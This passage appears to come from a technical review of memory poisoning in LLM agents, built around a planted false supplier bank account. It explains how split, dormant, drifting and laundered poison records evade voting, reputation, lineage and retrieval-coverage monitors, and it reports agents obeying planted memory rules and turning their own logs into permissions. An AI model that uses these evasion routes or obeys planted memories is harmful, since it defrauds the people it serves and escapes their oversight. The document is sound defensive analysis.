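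Xiang and colleagues explain the guarantee with a multiple-choice question and groups of one document each. Suppose the attacker controls k′ of the k retrieved documents. Among the answers from the other k − k′, let v₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and v₂ the number for the runner-up. If

v₁ − v₂ > k′

then the leading answer wins whatever the attacker writes, because k′ malicious documents can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. Answers of "I don't know" do not count. For open-ended questions, where two correct answers may use different words, RobustRAG counts keywords or combines the model's predictions one token at a time.

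Without an attack, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of one set of questions about recent events, compared with 69% for the ordinary system. Xiang and colleagues proved that RobustRAG would still answer 38% correctly under any attack within the assumed limit, a guarantee the ordinary system lacked. Most of the evaluation assumed very few malicious documents, such as one in ten. Xiang and colleagues say the task is feasible only when useful genuine documents outnumber malicious ones.

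That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Karunanidhi's agent retrieved 15 records per question, and three of them were false. Suppose the attacker in Hartwell's mailbox has sent the new account details and two reminders, while Hartwell has stated its real account only once. A request to pay an invoice then retrieves these four records and eleven others about prices and deliveries.

| What the record gives | Records | Share of the context | Share of the votes |
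|---|---|---|---|
| Account 4471 | 3 | 20% | 75% |
| Account 2085 | 1 | 7% | 25% |
| No account | 11 | 73% | none |

The model answers "I don't know" when it reads each of the eleven other records alone, so the false account wins by three votes to one even though 80% of the retrieved records are genuine. The keyword method can make this worse because it discards any keyword that appears fewer than a minimum number of times. If the minimum is half the number of answers given, or two in this case, the system drops 2085 and the model receives only 4471 when it writes its final answer.

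The system could guarantee the right answer against three false records only if it retrieved at least four genuine records that name 2085 and no genuine records that name another account. Retrieving 30 records instead of 15 would mostly add abstentions, since suppliers rarely repeat their bank details. The health-records agent probably benefited from a larger K because its memory held many examples of similar tasks.

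The assistant's own notes could supply the missing votes. If it has paid Hartwell 20 times and recorded each payment to 2085, the true account wins by 21 votes to three. But those votes would also block a real change of bank. The new account would need at least 22 records to win, and the assistant won't record payments to it while it keeps paying the old one. Xiang and colleagues did not design their guarantee for facts that change, and they treat dates as unreliable because an attacker can manipulate them.

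### First claims and compatible falsehoods

All these methods need something to compare with. When the company takes on a new supplier, there are no earlier bank details to check the first message against, so these methods can't catch an attacker who sends it. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning during memory formation, met this problem when it adapted A-MemGuard. The adapted defence skips validation when there is only one record, because there is no consensus to check it against. *MemForm* specifies that this does not count as finding the record safe. A developer should also mark the stored record as unchecked, or later sessions will treat its account number like a checked one.

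Checking a claim against other memories matters because agents usually accept a claim that nothing contradicts. In Li and colleagues' tests, when the shared store held a false claim and no competing one, the model that answered from the store repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases.

An attacker can also write a claim that fits everything already stored. Instead of replacing 2085, the attacker might write that Hartwell has opened a second account for packaging invoices and will keep the old one for everything else. Companies do have several accounts, so a check for contradictions won't flag the claim. The attacker can spread the claim over several messages, first mentioning a second account, then adding that payments into it clear faster, and finally giving the account number.

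Gao and colleagues tested single false records, claims split up in this way, and records that stay harmless until a certain situation arises. With no defence, the poisoned memory produced the attacker's intended response in 55% to 67% of cases across ten models. Checking records for consistency as they were written to memory greatly reduced attacks that used one openly false record, but it didn't reliably stop split or dormant attacks, because each piece looked plausible when it arrived.

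A screen that flags every new payee would catch the second account, but only because someone has already identified payees as a risk. It would do little to protect the many facts that nobody thought to screen.

### Agreement between records and agreement between sources

The three votes for 4471 came from one person. Counting them separately confuses how often a claim appears in memory with how much evidence there is for it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between records that influence a decision and records that support it, and notes that a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. The assistant's 20 payment notes also all follow from one original statement of the account number, so they add support only if Hartwell confirmed that the money arrived.

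One possible remedy is to count sources instead of records. Li and colleagues tested voting rules that merged near-duplicates and then required two separate groups of supporting records. These rules rejected true claims more often than false ones, admitting 5% to 13% of the true claims and 12% to 31% of the false ones. One likely reason is that many true claims had only one source, as Hartwell's bank details do. The rules can also count a false claim's single source as two if the copy uses different words.

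Removing duplicates from the store doesn't solve this either. When Li and colleagues used Mem0 as the store and admitted every claim, it merged 67% of the claims in runs with one model and 86% in runs with another. Most of these merges combined a false claim with a false belief already in the store. The store contained a false belief in 62% and 60% of runs, respectively, compared with 62% and 63% for a store that kept duplicates.

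Metadata about how the records arrived may reveal copies that aren't apparent from the text. Deshmukh and Das argue that coordinated attacks show up in this metadata, which most defences ignore, and their detector examines it across a batch of retrieved records. Three messages about a bank account from one login on the same afternoon might look suspicious. But a careful supplier that really has changed banks might send the same three messages, and an attacker can spread them over a month.

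Agreement about Hartwell's account is useful only if it comes from someone the attacker doesn't control, such as a bank that can confirm the account holder's name or a known contact who answers the phone. Louck counts only independent trusted principals for the same reason. The company still has to judge who is independent. Hartwell's finance manager and its bookkeeper have different names and passwords, but if both receive their mail on a server that the attacker has broken into, their agreement is no better evidence than a single message.

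## Detecting and tracing poison by its effects

When a false record has the right label, ordinary wording and no independent evidence against it, the company can still watch what the assistant does with it, but this evidence may come late. The record for account 4471 has no effect until someone asks the assistant to pay Hartwell, and the first visible effect may be the missing money.

### Poison that waits

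Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied sleeper memory poisoning in *Hidden in Memory*. In this attack, a document or web page leads an assistant to store a false memory about its user, and the memory stays dormant until a later conversation makes it relevant. They measured separately whether the assistant stored the memory, whether a later search retrieved it, and whether the retrieved memory changed the assistant's behaviour. Half of the later requests were on the same topic as the false memory. The table gives the ranges across six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

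| False memory about | Later request | Retrieved | Changed behaviour once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences and beliefs | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Preferences and beliefs | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Actions and tool use | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Actions and tool use | Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

Over all three stages combined, the attack succeeded on 41% to 74% of related requests when the false memories were about preferences, and on 3% to 66% when they were about actions. On unrelated requests, it succeeded at most 1% of the time for preferences and 5% for actions. The 3% result is probably from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stored only 6.5% of the false memories about actions when it managed its own memory.

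These figures make it hard to trust a test that finds no sign of poison. Suppose a security team suspects a document and tests the assistant on ordinary tasks unrelated to it. Even if the poison had a 5% chance of acting on each task, independently of the others, the team would need to run 14 tasks to have an even chance of seeing it act. Requesting a payment to Hartwell would probably reveal the effect at once, but a team that knew to try this would already know which record to check.

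Counting harmful actions also underestimates how much poison is in the store. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested an attack called GhostWriter on agents whose memories covered a five-day working week. The attacker's text reached memory in 98% of attempts on average, but it took effect in only 60%.

One effect of poison appears inside the model as soon as it reads a document. Pulipaka and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers a model computes internally while reading. The best probes ranked a poisoned document above a clean one 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Using probes requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. The poisoned documents also contained instructions designed to make the assistant store something, and the probes seem to detect the model's response to those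 instructions. A plain notice about a bank account can poison memory without such instructions, so probes may have nothing to detect.

#### Attacks spread over many steps

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. They studied four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks could pass checks that looked at one step at a time, and became apparent only in later interactions. The technology magazine Stuff republished their account from The Conversation, where academics write for the public.

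Gradual drift can get past a check that compares each note only with the previous one. In a made-up example, an agent remembers the largest invoice it may pay without asking, and each new note raises that limit by 5%. The check finds only a small change each time, but after 15 notes the limit has more than doubled. Comparing each note with the original limit would catch this, provided the system keeps the original and nobody has a good reason to raise the limit.

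Some of the simulated attacks also looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they succeeded. A monitor that cancels its alert when behaviour improves could therefore do so too early. The published account is a good argument for testing agents over whole sequences of sessions, but it gives no detection or false-alarm rates and doesn't show that any particular monitor would work.

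### Reputations that change with behaviour

A system can also keep a running score for each source and lower it when the source misbehaves. A common method is a Beta reputation, named after the probability distribution behind it. The score is

reputation = (α + good) / (α + β + good + bad)

where "good" and "bad" count the source's past writes, and α and β set the starting point. *SuperLocalMemory* uses α = 2 and β = 1 in its tests, so a new agent starts at 2/3. It blocks an agent from writing or deleting when its score falls below 0.3.

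If each write counts equally, the formula gives these scores:

| History | Reputation |
|---|---|
| No writes yet | 0.667 |
| 100 good writes | 0.990 |
| 100 good writes, then 5 false ones | 0.944 |
| Hartwell's 988 true and 12 false records | 0.987 |
| 100 good writes, then 238 false ones | 0.299 |

A source with 100 good writes can add five false ones and keep a score of 0.944, well above a newcomer's. The system would block it only after 238 false writes. The defence would perform worse than these figures if the system failed to recognise some of the false writes. Hartwell's mailbox would score 0.987 even if somebody had identified all twelve false records.

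In *SuperLocalMemory*'s sleeper test, an agent carried out 100 normal operations and then 100 that injected contradictory content, and its score fell 72%, from 0.902 to 0.249. Counting good and bad operations equally would have left the score at about 0.50, so the test must have weighed bad operations more heavily. The exact weight is unclear because the published description gives an update rule that starts every agent at 1.0, while the tests use another that starts at 0.667.

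The two reported scores still allow an estimate of the damage. If each bad operation added the same weight, the score crossed 0.3 at about the 77th operation. The agent would have injected about 76 pieces of false content before the block took effect. The block doesn't remove that content, and an attacker needs only one piece of it to redirect Hartwell's payments.

A developer can make the score react faster by counting only recent behaviour. With a window of 20 writes, five false writes lower the score to 0.739, still far above the blocking threshold. A shorter window or a heavier penalty would catch an attacker sooner, but it would also penalise a clerk who made several typing errors in a week.

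The attacker in Hartwell's mailbox has a further advantage because the real staff still use it. *SuperLocalMemory* describes a rule that lowers a source's score by 0.02 for a contradictory write and raises it by 0.01 for a consistent one, before an adjustment that shrinks later changes. Two routine delivery notes from an honest clerk would therefore roughly offset the penalty for one false account number.

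Contradictions are also an ambiguous sign of poisoning, because a genuine change of bank would count against Hartwell as much as the fraud would. If the assistant has already accepted 4471, the next honest message that mentions 2085 will contradict its memory.

If the score does eventually fall, applying the new score to everything from Hartwell penalises 988 genuine records along with the 12 false ones, and 2085 and 4471 still tie. The earlier false records keep their old score if the new one applies only to new records. Blocking new writes would also stop the real clerk from warning the assistant that someone has taken over the mailbox.

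### Traces in the tool log

Agent software often logs each tool call, so a monitor can read these logs as well as the memory records. A simple detector would look for a memory search followed by a risky action, such as a payment or an email to an outsider. If the agent can reach its memory only through a logged search, a poisoned record cannot cause a risky action without leaving this pattern in the log.

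The pattern disappears if the software loads memories into the context automatically, as Hermes does, because there may then be no search to log.

A worse problem is that legitimate work produces the same pattern, because the assistant also looks up the account number before it pays the right account. Suppose poison causes 100 of an agent's 10,000 risky actions, and the pattern precedes all 100 and a quarter of the other 9,900. The detector then raises 2,575 alarms, of which about 4% are real. If the assistant looked up every payee, 1% would be real, the same as if the detector had flagged actions at random.

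Both the attack and most legitimate payments need a memory search before the payment, so flagging that search makes a poor alarm and is not much better as a first filter for a stricter check. Adding a second rule that flags recipients outside the company wouldn't narrow the results much for an accounts department, because all its suppliers are outside the company.

The log is more useful after something has gone wrong. If it lists the records each search returned, an investigator looking into a bad payment can start with perhaps fifteen records instead of the whole store.

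### Removing a record and running the task again

A log of a failure does not always show its cause. Ahad and colleagues applied three attribution methods from Who&When, a published study of how to find the cause when a group of agents fails, to 64 failures caused by their planted compliance policies. One method attributed all 64 failures to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. Their abstract's statement that the attribution system blamed the model in all 64 cases is true of only the first method.

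A company that wrongly blames the model may retrain it and leave the planted policy in the memory store, and the failure will return. Ahad and colleagues explain this mistake with a theorem that any series of session logs from an agent with poisoned memory could also have come from a badly behaved agent with clean memory. The theorem holds if investigators look only at the agents' behaviour and can't tell the planted policy from a real one, so it doesn't apply to an investigator who asks the compliance department whether it wrote the policy.

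The alternative is to change the memory and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Ahad and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Composition Testing. It works as follows:

1. Run the task several times with the full memory, and take a majority vote on whether the harm occurs. If it doesn't, stop.
2. Sort the records by how often the agents retrieve them.
3. Take out the first record, run the task several more times, and vote again.
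4. If the harm has gone, name that record as the cause. Otherwise put it back and try the next one.

The tests covered 25 scenarios with an attack and 14 without, built from eight planted documents. The method identified the right document in 21 of the 25 attack scenarios. The abstract reports 87.5%, or 21 of 24, because Ahad and colleagues exclude one scenario in which the harm did not recur in the first step. In the other three, gpt-oss-20b kept including patient identifiers after the document was removed. RAGForensics, an existing tool that judges documents by their content, found the cause in none of the 25, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage because Ahad and colleagues had written the documents to pass content checks.

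With 24 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 87.5% runs from about 69% to 96%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the scenarios share eight documents. The method raised no false alarms in the 14 scenarios without an attack, but a method with a 19% false-alarm rate would also raise none in 14 such scenarios about 5% of the time. The algorithm also stops at its first step when there is no harm to explain, so if the 14 scenarios contained no harm, it was nearly guaranteed to raise no false alarms.

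A more serious error would be to blame an innocent record when the harm is real. This can happen by chance because a language model's output varies from run to run. Suppose a poisoned record causes harm in 80% of runs, and the investigator runs the task three times after removing each record and takes a majority vote. When the removed record is innocent, the vote will still be "no harm" about 10% of the time. If the investigator tests ten innocent records before the guilty one, the chance of blaming one of them is 67%. Nine runs per record would lower that chance to 18% but take three times as much compute.

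#### A cause is not always a falsehood

Counterfactual tests can find a poisoned record that looks harmless, which methods that judge records by their appearance can miss. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight after retrieving five memories. One memory looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but gives an attacker's payment address. A text screen would have flagged the suspicious one. Rerunning the agent with altered memories identifies the poisoned one, because only changing the routine-looking memory prevents the theft.

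But the test only identifies which record caused an action, and can't show whether that record was false. If the assistant pays 4471, an investigator can remove the record for 4471, see the payment go to 2085 instead, and conclude that the removed record was responsible. The same procedure would just as readily identify the true record as the cause of a correct payment to 2085. Someone has to know beforehand that the outcome was wrong. Ahad and colleagues could recognise a forbidden identifier whenever it appeared in a report, but a company may learn of a mistaken bank transfer only when Hartwell complains about an unpaid invoice.

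Counterfactual testing is therefore a tool for investigating known failures. *MemAudit* (2026) uses it this way, combining a score for each memory's influence on the harm with a graph of how well the memories fit together.

#### What the reruns cost

If an action drew on fifteen records, running the task nine times with the full memory and nine times after removing each record takes 144 runs. Each run must take place in a copy of the real environment, because a run in the real one could send Hartwell another payment.

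Pan and colleagues reduce the noise by restoring the saved state from just before the action and continuing from there twice, with the same model, tools and random seed. The two continuations differ in a single record. Deleting that record can change two things at once, because the next record in the ranking may move up into the empty slot. Pan and colleagues instead replace it with a version from which a language model has removed suspected harmful instructions and kept the harmless content. In the Hartwell case, though, the harmful part is an account number, and the language model has no basis for removing 4471 rather than 2085.

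Even so, an action with fifteen memories needs fifteen extra continuations, each of which may take many more steps. That is too slow while a clerk is waiting. Pan and colleagues therefore do the reruns in advance and use the results to train a second model. For each retrieved memory, this model predicts separately whether neutralising it would change the agent's next action, remove an attack, remove a policy violation, or rescue the task. The system neutralises the memory if any of the four predictions passes a threshold.

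At that point the method again judges memories by what is visible before the action. Training gives it a better target than general suspicion, and it can use the task as well as the text. But it still can't distinguish a true notice of a new bank account from a false one that looks like it in the same context.

### Several records at once

Removing one record at a time works best when a single record is responsible. If the attacker has planted three redundant records naming 4471, removing any one leaves the other two, so the assistant still pays 4471 and the test doesn't reveal a cause.

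In the opposite case, an attacker can split a claim so that no piece does harm without the others, as in the tests by Gao and colleagues. This is easier to detect, because removing any piece stops the harm, but harder to clean up. The test identifies only the first piece removed, and the rest stay in memory, where a single new message could supply the missing piece.

Researchers have built attacks that spread their effect in this way. *MemIncept* generates ordinary-looking queries that plant records designed to jointly influence the agent. Pan and colleagues describe MemCollusion, which combines harmless fragments into a harmful group.

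An investigator could test groups of records, but the number of groups grows quickly. Fifteen records form 105 pairs, 455 triples and 32,768 subsets in all. A store of 1,000 records has 499,500 pairs. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that the number of tests in a complete search could double with each added record, and suggest searching the most likely combinations first.

For a bank account, a shortcut is to group the records by what they claim. Removing every record that names 4471 takes one set of reruns and would expose all three planted records together. This works only if the records share something easy to search for. The ten abstract policies in Ahad and colleagues' own set never name the forbidden identifier, so they would be much harder to group.

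### The Retrieval-Coverage Dilemma

Ahad and colleagues also looked for a sign that would show up before any harm was done. Their three agents search the shared store for different purposes, and a planted policy that is to affect all of them has to turn up in all three searches. In their tests, an ordinary document turned up in one at most. They measure a document's breadth with a score they call Wide Retrieval Coverage:

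WRC(m) = 1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(qᵢ, qⱼ)

Here n is the number of searches, and the sum runs over every pair of different searches qᵢ and qⱼ that both retrieve document m. The distance d is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two searches. A document scores high when very different searches retrieve it, and zero when only one search does.

The Retrieval-Coverage Dilemma is the claim that an attacker cannot escape this measure without weakening the attack. Formally, if an attacker narrows a planted document m into a version m′ whose score is below the alarm threshold, then

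success rate of m′ ≤ success rate of m

with equality only if the original attack was already at its minimum. Ahad and colleagues tried five ways of narrowing five documents. In 11 of the 25 attempts, the score fell below the threshold and the attack stopped working. No attempt got below the threshold with the attack intact. The fall in the score and the fall in success were strongly correlated (r = 0.86).

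This is weaker than the abstract's claim that adaptive attackers cannot bypass the defence. The inequality rules out a narrow version that works as well as the original, but not one that works nearly as well. Twenty-five failed attempts are some evidence that such versions are hard to write, but they don't show that none exist.

The claim also assumes that the attack needs breadth, but Ahad and colleagues' own results count against that. In their long-running trial, the attack reached its full effect as soon as one agent retrieved the document. In a quarter of the valid cases, the document changed the output of only one of the three agents. Hartwell's false account number has to turn up in only one kind of search, a request for payment details, so it would score zero, as the true number would.

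An attacker who does want to reach every agent can plant several narrow documents, one for each agent. Ahad and colleagues concede that this would evade the monitor, and they limit their theorem to single documents. Genuine documents can also be broad. A rule that every report must follow the house style could reasonably turn up in all three searches, and the monitor would flag it.

The monitor separated planted from ordinary documents perfectly in the tests, but the selection of cases probably helped. A planted document counted as valid only if most of the agents' searches retrieved it, so the valid cases were broad by definition. The published scores also can't have been calculated with the printed formula. Three directions can be at most 120 degrees apart from each other, which limits the formula's score for three searches to 1.5, but the reported scores run from 1.48 to 1.54. Counting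 each pair twice would explain scores this high and would not change which documents rank highest, but anyone who copied the formula and the threshold of 1.4848 would get a monitor that almost never raised an alarm.

### Repairing the memory

Once the company knows the record for 4471 is false, it can delete the record quickly. But by then the assistant may have paid the account several times, noted each payment, and summarised the notes in a monthly supplier report. Those later records can keep the false number in use after the original record is deleted.

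To find the records derived from a false one, the system needs to log which records were in the context when it wrote each new one. It can then mark the false record, mark everything written in a session that retrieved a marked record, and repeat until nothing new turns up. This will also mark some records that the false one didn't affect, because a session may retrieve fifteen records and use only one. But it gives a reviewer a list to work through, which can include records that a search for "4471" would miss, such as a summary that says only that Hartwell's new account is working well.

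Many systems do not keep this information. *SuperLocalMemory* lets an administrator pull out everything from one author, but its change history doesn't list the other records that a summary drew on. If a trusted agent summarised the false record, the summary appears under that agent's name.

The company could instead restore a copy of the whole memory from before the March message. This removes the false record and everything that came from it, without having to trace them. But it also removes every genuine record added since then, from every supplier. If the company discovers the fraud in June, it loses three months of price and delivery records, along with any real changes of bank account.

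A compromise is to restore the old copy, leave out the false message, and rerun the usual memory update on the transcript of each later session in order. This keeps most of what the assistant learned in those months. But the false record influenced the later sessions, and their transcripts contain payments to 4471 and the assistant's statements that the account is Hartwell's. Unless someone edits these out, the update will store the false number again. The update also usually involves a language model, so the rebuilt records may differ from the originals in other ways.

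Deleting a poisoned record can also leave the assistant without the correct one. Under Mem0's original design, the model might have deleted the record for 2085 in response to the new account number. Removing 4471 would then leave the assistant with no account for Hartwell, and somebody would have to restore 2085 from a backup. Other parts of the system may also need correcting. Hartwell's reputation score may have fallen because of messages it didn't send, and a defence that saves rejected plans as lessons may have stored a warning against the true account.

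After the repair, the company should run the failed task again to check that the problem is gone. In three scenarios, patient identifiers kept appearing after Ahad and colleagues removed the planted document. They attributed this to gpt-oss-20b itself, which tended to produce such identifiers when the memory was full of clinical terms, and the problem recurred in all six of their experimental runs. Whatever the cause, an administrator who deleted the document and closed the case would have left the problem unresolved.

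None of this reverses what the assistant has already done. The company can use the retrieval log to list every payment and email that followed a search returning the false record, then deal with each one separately. A bank may be able to recall a recent transfer if the money is still in the account, but Hartwell will still expect its invoices to be paid. The company cannot take back customer data emailed to a stranger.

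## Limiting what a remembered claim can authorise

Deleting the record for account 4471 won't bring the money back, so the company also needs a way to stop the payment when nobody has noticed the poison. It could let the assistant keep everything Hartwell has written about its bank details and use it to answer questions, but block the assistant from sending money on that basis.

Many agents do not make this separation. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted a harmless rule in an OpenClaw agent's memory files, telling it to include a short review of risks and assumptions in its documents. The agent followed the rule in 14 of 30 tasks, although no user had asked for it. It followed the rule in four tasks when memory also held a policy limiting unrequested additions, and in none when the user's instruction overrode the rule. People can therefore overrule a remembered claim, but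 only if they anticipate it.

### Authority fixed by origin

Louck's defence is called TMA-NM ("Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable"). A monitor, an ordinary program outside the language model, controls what the agent writes to memory and which actions it can take.

When the agent writes a record, the monitor decides what that record can authorise, based only on the channel the record came through. Records from the user or a trusted tool can support consequential actions, such as making a payment, changing settings or sending data out. The agent's own notes can inform its work but have less authority. Untrusted outside content can't authorise anything, though the agent can still read it.

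One reason to rank the agent's notes below the user's words is that a memory writer can turn the agent's own logged actions into permissions. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* tested feeding an agent's action log back into its history for three rounds. The memory writer created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's log lines, compared with 4 in a control. Most of the harm was to ordinary work, since the rate of legitimate actions ended 14.3 percentage points below the control, while the rate of unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

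Anything derived from an untrusted record is also untrusted. If the assistant summarises a stranger's email, the summary is untrusted however it is worded. The monitor can't inspect what happens inside a tool, so it checks the inputs to each call and gives the output the lowest trust level among them. The company also keeps a list of tools whose output it accepts as authoritative, and the output of any other tool is untrusted. A document search that can return text from an outsider's PDF should stay off that list, because even a trusted search request can return untrusted text.

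This inheritance could make much of the memory untrusted over time. Suppose 10% of records are untrusted, the assistant retrieves 15 at random for each task, and the monitor treats all 15 as sources of the note the assistant writes afterwards. All 15 would be trusted only about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵), so about 79% of new notes would be untrusted. Tracking individual values would reduce this, but Louck leaves full tracking to future work.

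Before a consequential action, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. Read the value that matters for security, v, from the proposed action. For a payment, this is the payee's account.
2. Collect U, the retrieved untrusted records that push the agent towards v.
3. If U is empty, allow the action.
4. Otherwise, collect C, the independent trusted principals that support v. If there are at least two, raise the authority of the records in U and allow the action.
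5. Otherwise, if the user has freshly authorised this exact action, use up that authorisation and allow the action.
6. Otherwise, refuse.

The user's authorisation covers one tool, value and amount, and includes a timestamp and a single-use number. If the payee changes after the clerk approves a payment, the approval no longer applies. The monitor also logs its decisions, which helps investigators but doesn't block attacks. The log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so editing an old entry breaks the chain.

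Other researchers have proposed similar rules. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a "non-amplification firewall", under which a memory can never have more authority than the observation it came from. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tested seven ways of condensing histories into memories, with seven language models, and found that condensing could erase differences in authority. Predicting each memory's authority and storing it as a label substantially reduced unauthorised tool use, with little effect on harmless tasks.

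### Derivation links in MemLineage

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, also aim to keep memories available while blocking dangerous actions based on them. Each writer signs its records with a private key, and a tamper-evident log stores a fingerprint of each record. The system then links every new record to the records that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much the older record, p, influenced the new one, c. The new record's status is

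trust(c) = max trust(p), over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

where 0 means trusted, 3 means external, and τ is a threshold. Higher numbers are less safe, so the record takes the status of its least trusted strong parent. If no parent passes the threshold, the default is 0, or trusted.

Suppose the assistant summarises a stranger's email about account 4471, and the threshold τ is 0.3. If the link to the email has a weight of 0.5, the summary counts as external and can't justify a payment. If the weight is 0.2, the link falls below the threshold, so the summary becomes trusted and the payment can go through. Ouyang and Hou report both outcomes for these weights. They also work through a case where the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewrite. By the fifth rewrite it is about 0.22, which is below the threshold, so the summary is no longer traced to the email.

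A developer can avoid this by giving every record in the context a weight of 1, as Ouyang and Hou did in their main tests. That is close to Louck's rule of passing on untrusted status. For the comparison defence, Louck instead assumes that a summary loses its link to the original and is then trusted by default, so that defence's results apply better to systems that estimate influence than to every version of MemLineage.

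Attacks relayed by a trusted tool are harder to stop with derivation links. Their success rate stayed at 74% even when the system refused actions with unclear origins, because the link to the tool is genuine. TMA-NM blocks these attacks by marking the tool's output as untrusted when its inputs are untrusted.

MemLineage also lets developers restrict which sources may supply individual parts of an action. For example, a developer can require a payment's recipient to come from a trusted bill or a fresh request from the user. If an untrusted note names a different recipient from the one on a trusted bill, the system can use the bill's recipient and continue. In 13 scripted cases that mixed trusted and untrusted content, this rule blocked every value the attacker supplied and allowed nine of the intended actions. A rule that blocked any action with untrusted content in the context allowed none.

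The substitution could backfire for Hartwell. If a bill from the hijacked mailbox names 4471 and an unverified note names 2085, the system would replace the correct number with the false one. Ouyang and Hou assume that the attacker does not hold a registered writer's key, which rules out an attacker who can sign as Hartwell.

### What the theorems and tests establish

Louck's formal guarantee concerns any record x that leads to a consequential action. In simplified form:

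origin(x) = untrusted ⇒ at least two independent trusted principals support the value, or the user has freshly authorised the action

He checked this property in the same small model that produced the three-step laundering attack. His first theorem, which that attack demonstrates, is that the property fails under defences that judge records by their text or by links inferred from it. The second is that the property also fails if the monitor doesn't record origins when it writes to memory, so recording them is necessary within this model. The third is that origin binding, together with the rule on corroboration and user authorisation, keeps the property true in all 3,270 states the model can reach.

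To extend the third result to larger memories, Louck used an inductive invariant, a condition that stays true after every step. The model checker confirmed the invariant for the small model. Louck then argued by hand that no step depends on the number of records or sessions. This argument is plausible, but it is not a complete machine-checked proof for memories of any size.

The main benchmark used eight models in simulated tasks, and the table gives pooled percentages. The third defence follows derivation links. The fourth tracks trust within a session but assumes that stored memory is clean.

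| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Corroborated legitimate actions that went ahead | Uncorroborated legitimate actions that went ahead without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Single-session tracking | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

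TMA-NM's last figure reflects extra work as well as protection, because someone has to confirm each of those legitimate actions. Corroboration mainly makes the strict origin rule usable. When Louck removed it from the design in a related test, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks done correctly fell from 96% to 77%.

The 0% for laundered attacks covers 576 attempts, 192 for each of the three routes. The gate is a fixed rule, so if the labels are correct, its decisions don't depend on which model proposes the action. That is an advantage over a language-model judge, whose results varied with the model and the threshold. But it also means that running more models does little to test whether the labels are correct, which is where the gate is most likely to fail in a company.

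The guarantee also held in a test with Mem0, which rewrites the facts it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without the defence and in none with it. The monitor kept its labels and its count of supporting principals outside Mem0, so merging or rewording a record could not change them.

Louck also varied the number of principals required, k, and the number available, m, from one to four. When m was less than k, an uncorroborated value needed confirmation; otherwise, the action went ahead automatically. The rule specifies this behaviour, so the result is evidence that the code works, but not that real companies will have enough independent sources. The attacks failed at every value of k, but there were only 18 attempts at each.

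### A false account number from a trusted source

Suppose the company has put Hartwell's mailbox on its list of authoritative sources, and every message carries a valid signature. The attacker takes over the mailbox and sends the March message about account 4471. The monitor labels the record trusted because the message did come from Hartwell's mailbox.

Weeks later the clerk asks the assistant to pay an invoice. The assistant retrieves the records for 2085 and 4471, chooses the newer account, and proposes the payment. In step 1, the monitor identifies 4471 as the value that matters. In step 2, it looks for untrusted records that support 4471 and finds none. In step 3, it allows the payment without reaching step 4, where it would check whether a second principal agrees.

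Louck's formal guarantee still holds, because it covers only records of untrusted origin. But he also claims that requiring two independent principals bounds the damage from any single compromised channel. The algorithm doesn't support that claim when the compromised channel supplies the value.

Louck's discussion of limitations has the same problem. He acknowledges that a fully compromised trusted tool could launder a value, and gives this as the reason for requiring two sources. Later in the same list, he writes that values from the user's task or a trusted tool "act with no prompt". The second statement matches the algorithm, and it means that a single compromised source is enough to launder a value.

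The two-principal rule does help when a stranger emails the company about 4471 and the attacker also controls one trusted principal, which confirms the number. The stranger's record is untrusted, so the monitor reaches step 4 and finds only one supporter. Louck tested compromised principals in this supporting role with three models. Attacks never succeeded with one compromised principal, but succeeded 67% of the time with two independent ones. Requiring three principals reduced that to zero. No compromised principal wrote the false value itself in these tests, and raising k to three or even ten would not affect a payment that the monitor allows in step 3.

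Planting extra support elsewhere would therefore hurt an attacker in Hartwell's mailbox. If the assistant also retrieved an untrusted email naming 4471, U would no longer be empty and the monitor would require corroboration. Read literally, the algorithm also lets a stranger disrupt correct payments by sending an email that names 2085, the true number. That number would then have untrusted support, and the mailbox alone could not clear it.

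Step 3 also lets through honest mistakes, because it checks only that the value didn't come from untrusted memory, not that anything trustworthy supports it. A typing error by Hartwell's clerk would pass, and so would an account number the model had garbled, as long as no untrusted record supported it.

### Confirming payees whatever their label

The company could leave Hartwell's mailbox untrusted. In a ranking system, a heavy penalty on the channel can hide Hartwell's genuine records. TMA-NM lets the assistant read them and restricts only what they can authorise. The assistant could still answer questions about prices and deliveries, but a payment to Hartwell would need either two other principals to support the account number or a fresh approval from the clerk.

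A more targeted repair is to remove step 3 for high-impact values, so that the monitor always counts independent support for them. These values should include payees, new access rights and addresses that receive confidential data. If the mailbox counts as one trusted principal, an account number from Hartwell needs support from one more. The table shows how this rule would work, though Louck did not test it.

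| Account number | Apparent support | Original algorithm | Without step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2085, already verified | mailbox and supplier register | pays | pays |
| 4471, from the attacker | mailbox | pays | asks for confirmation |
| A genuine new account | mailbox | pays | asks for confirmation |
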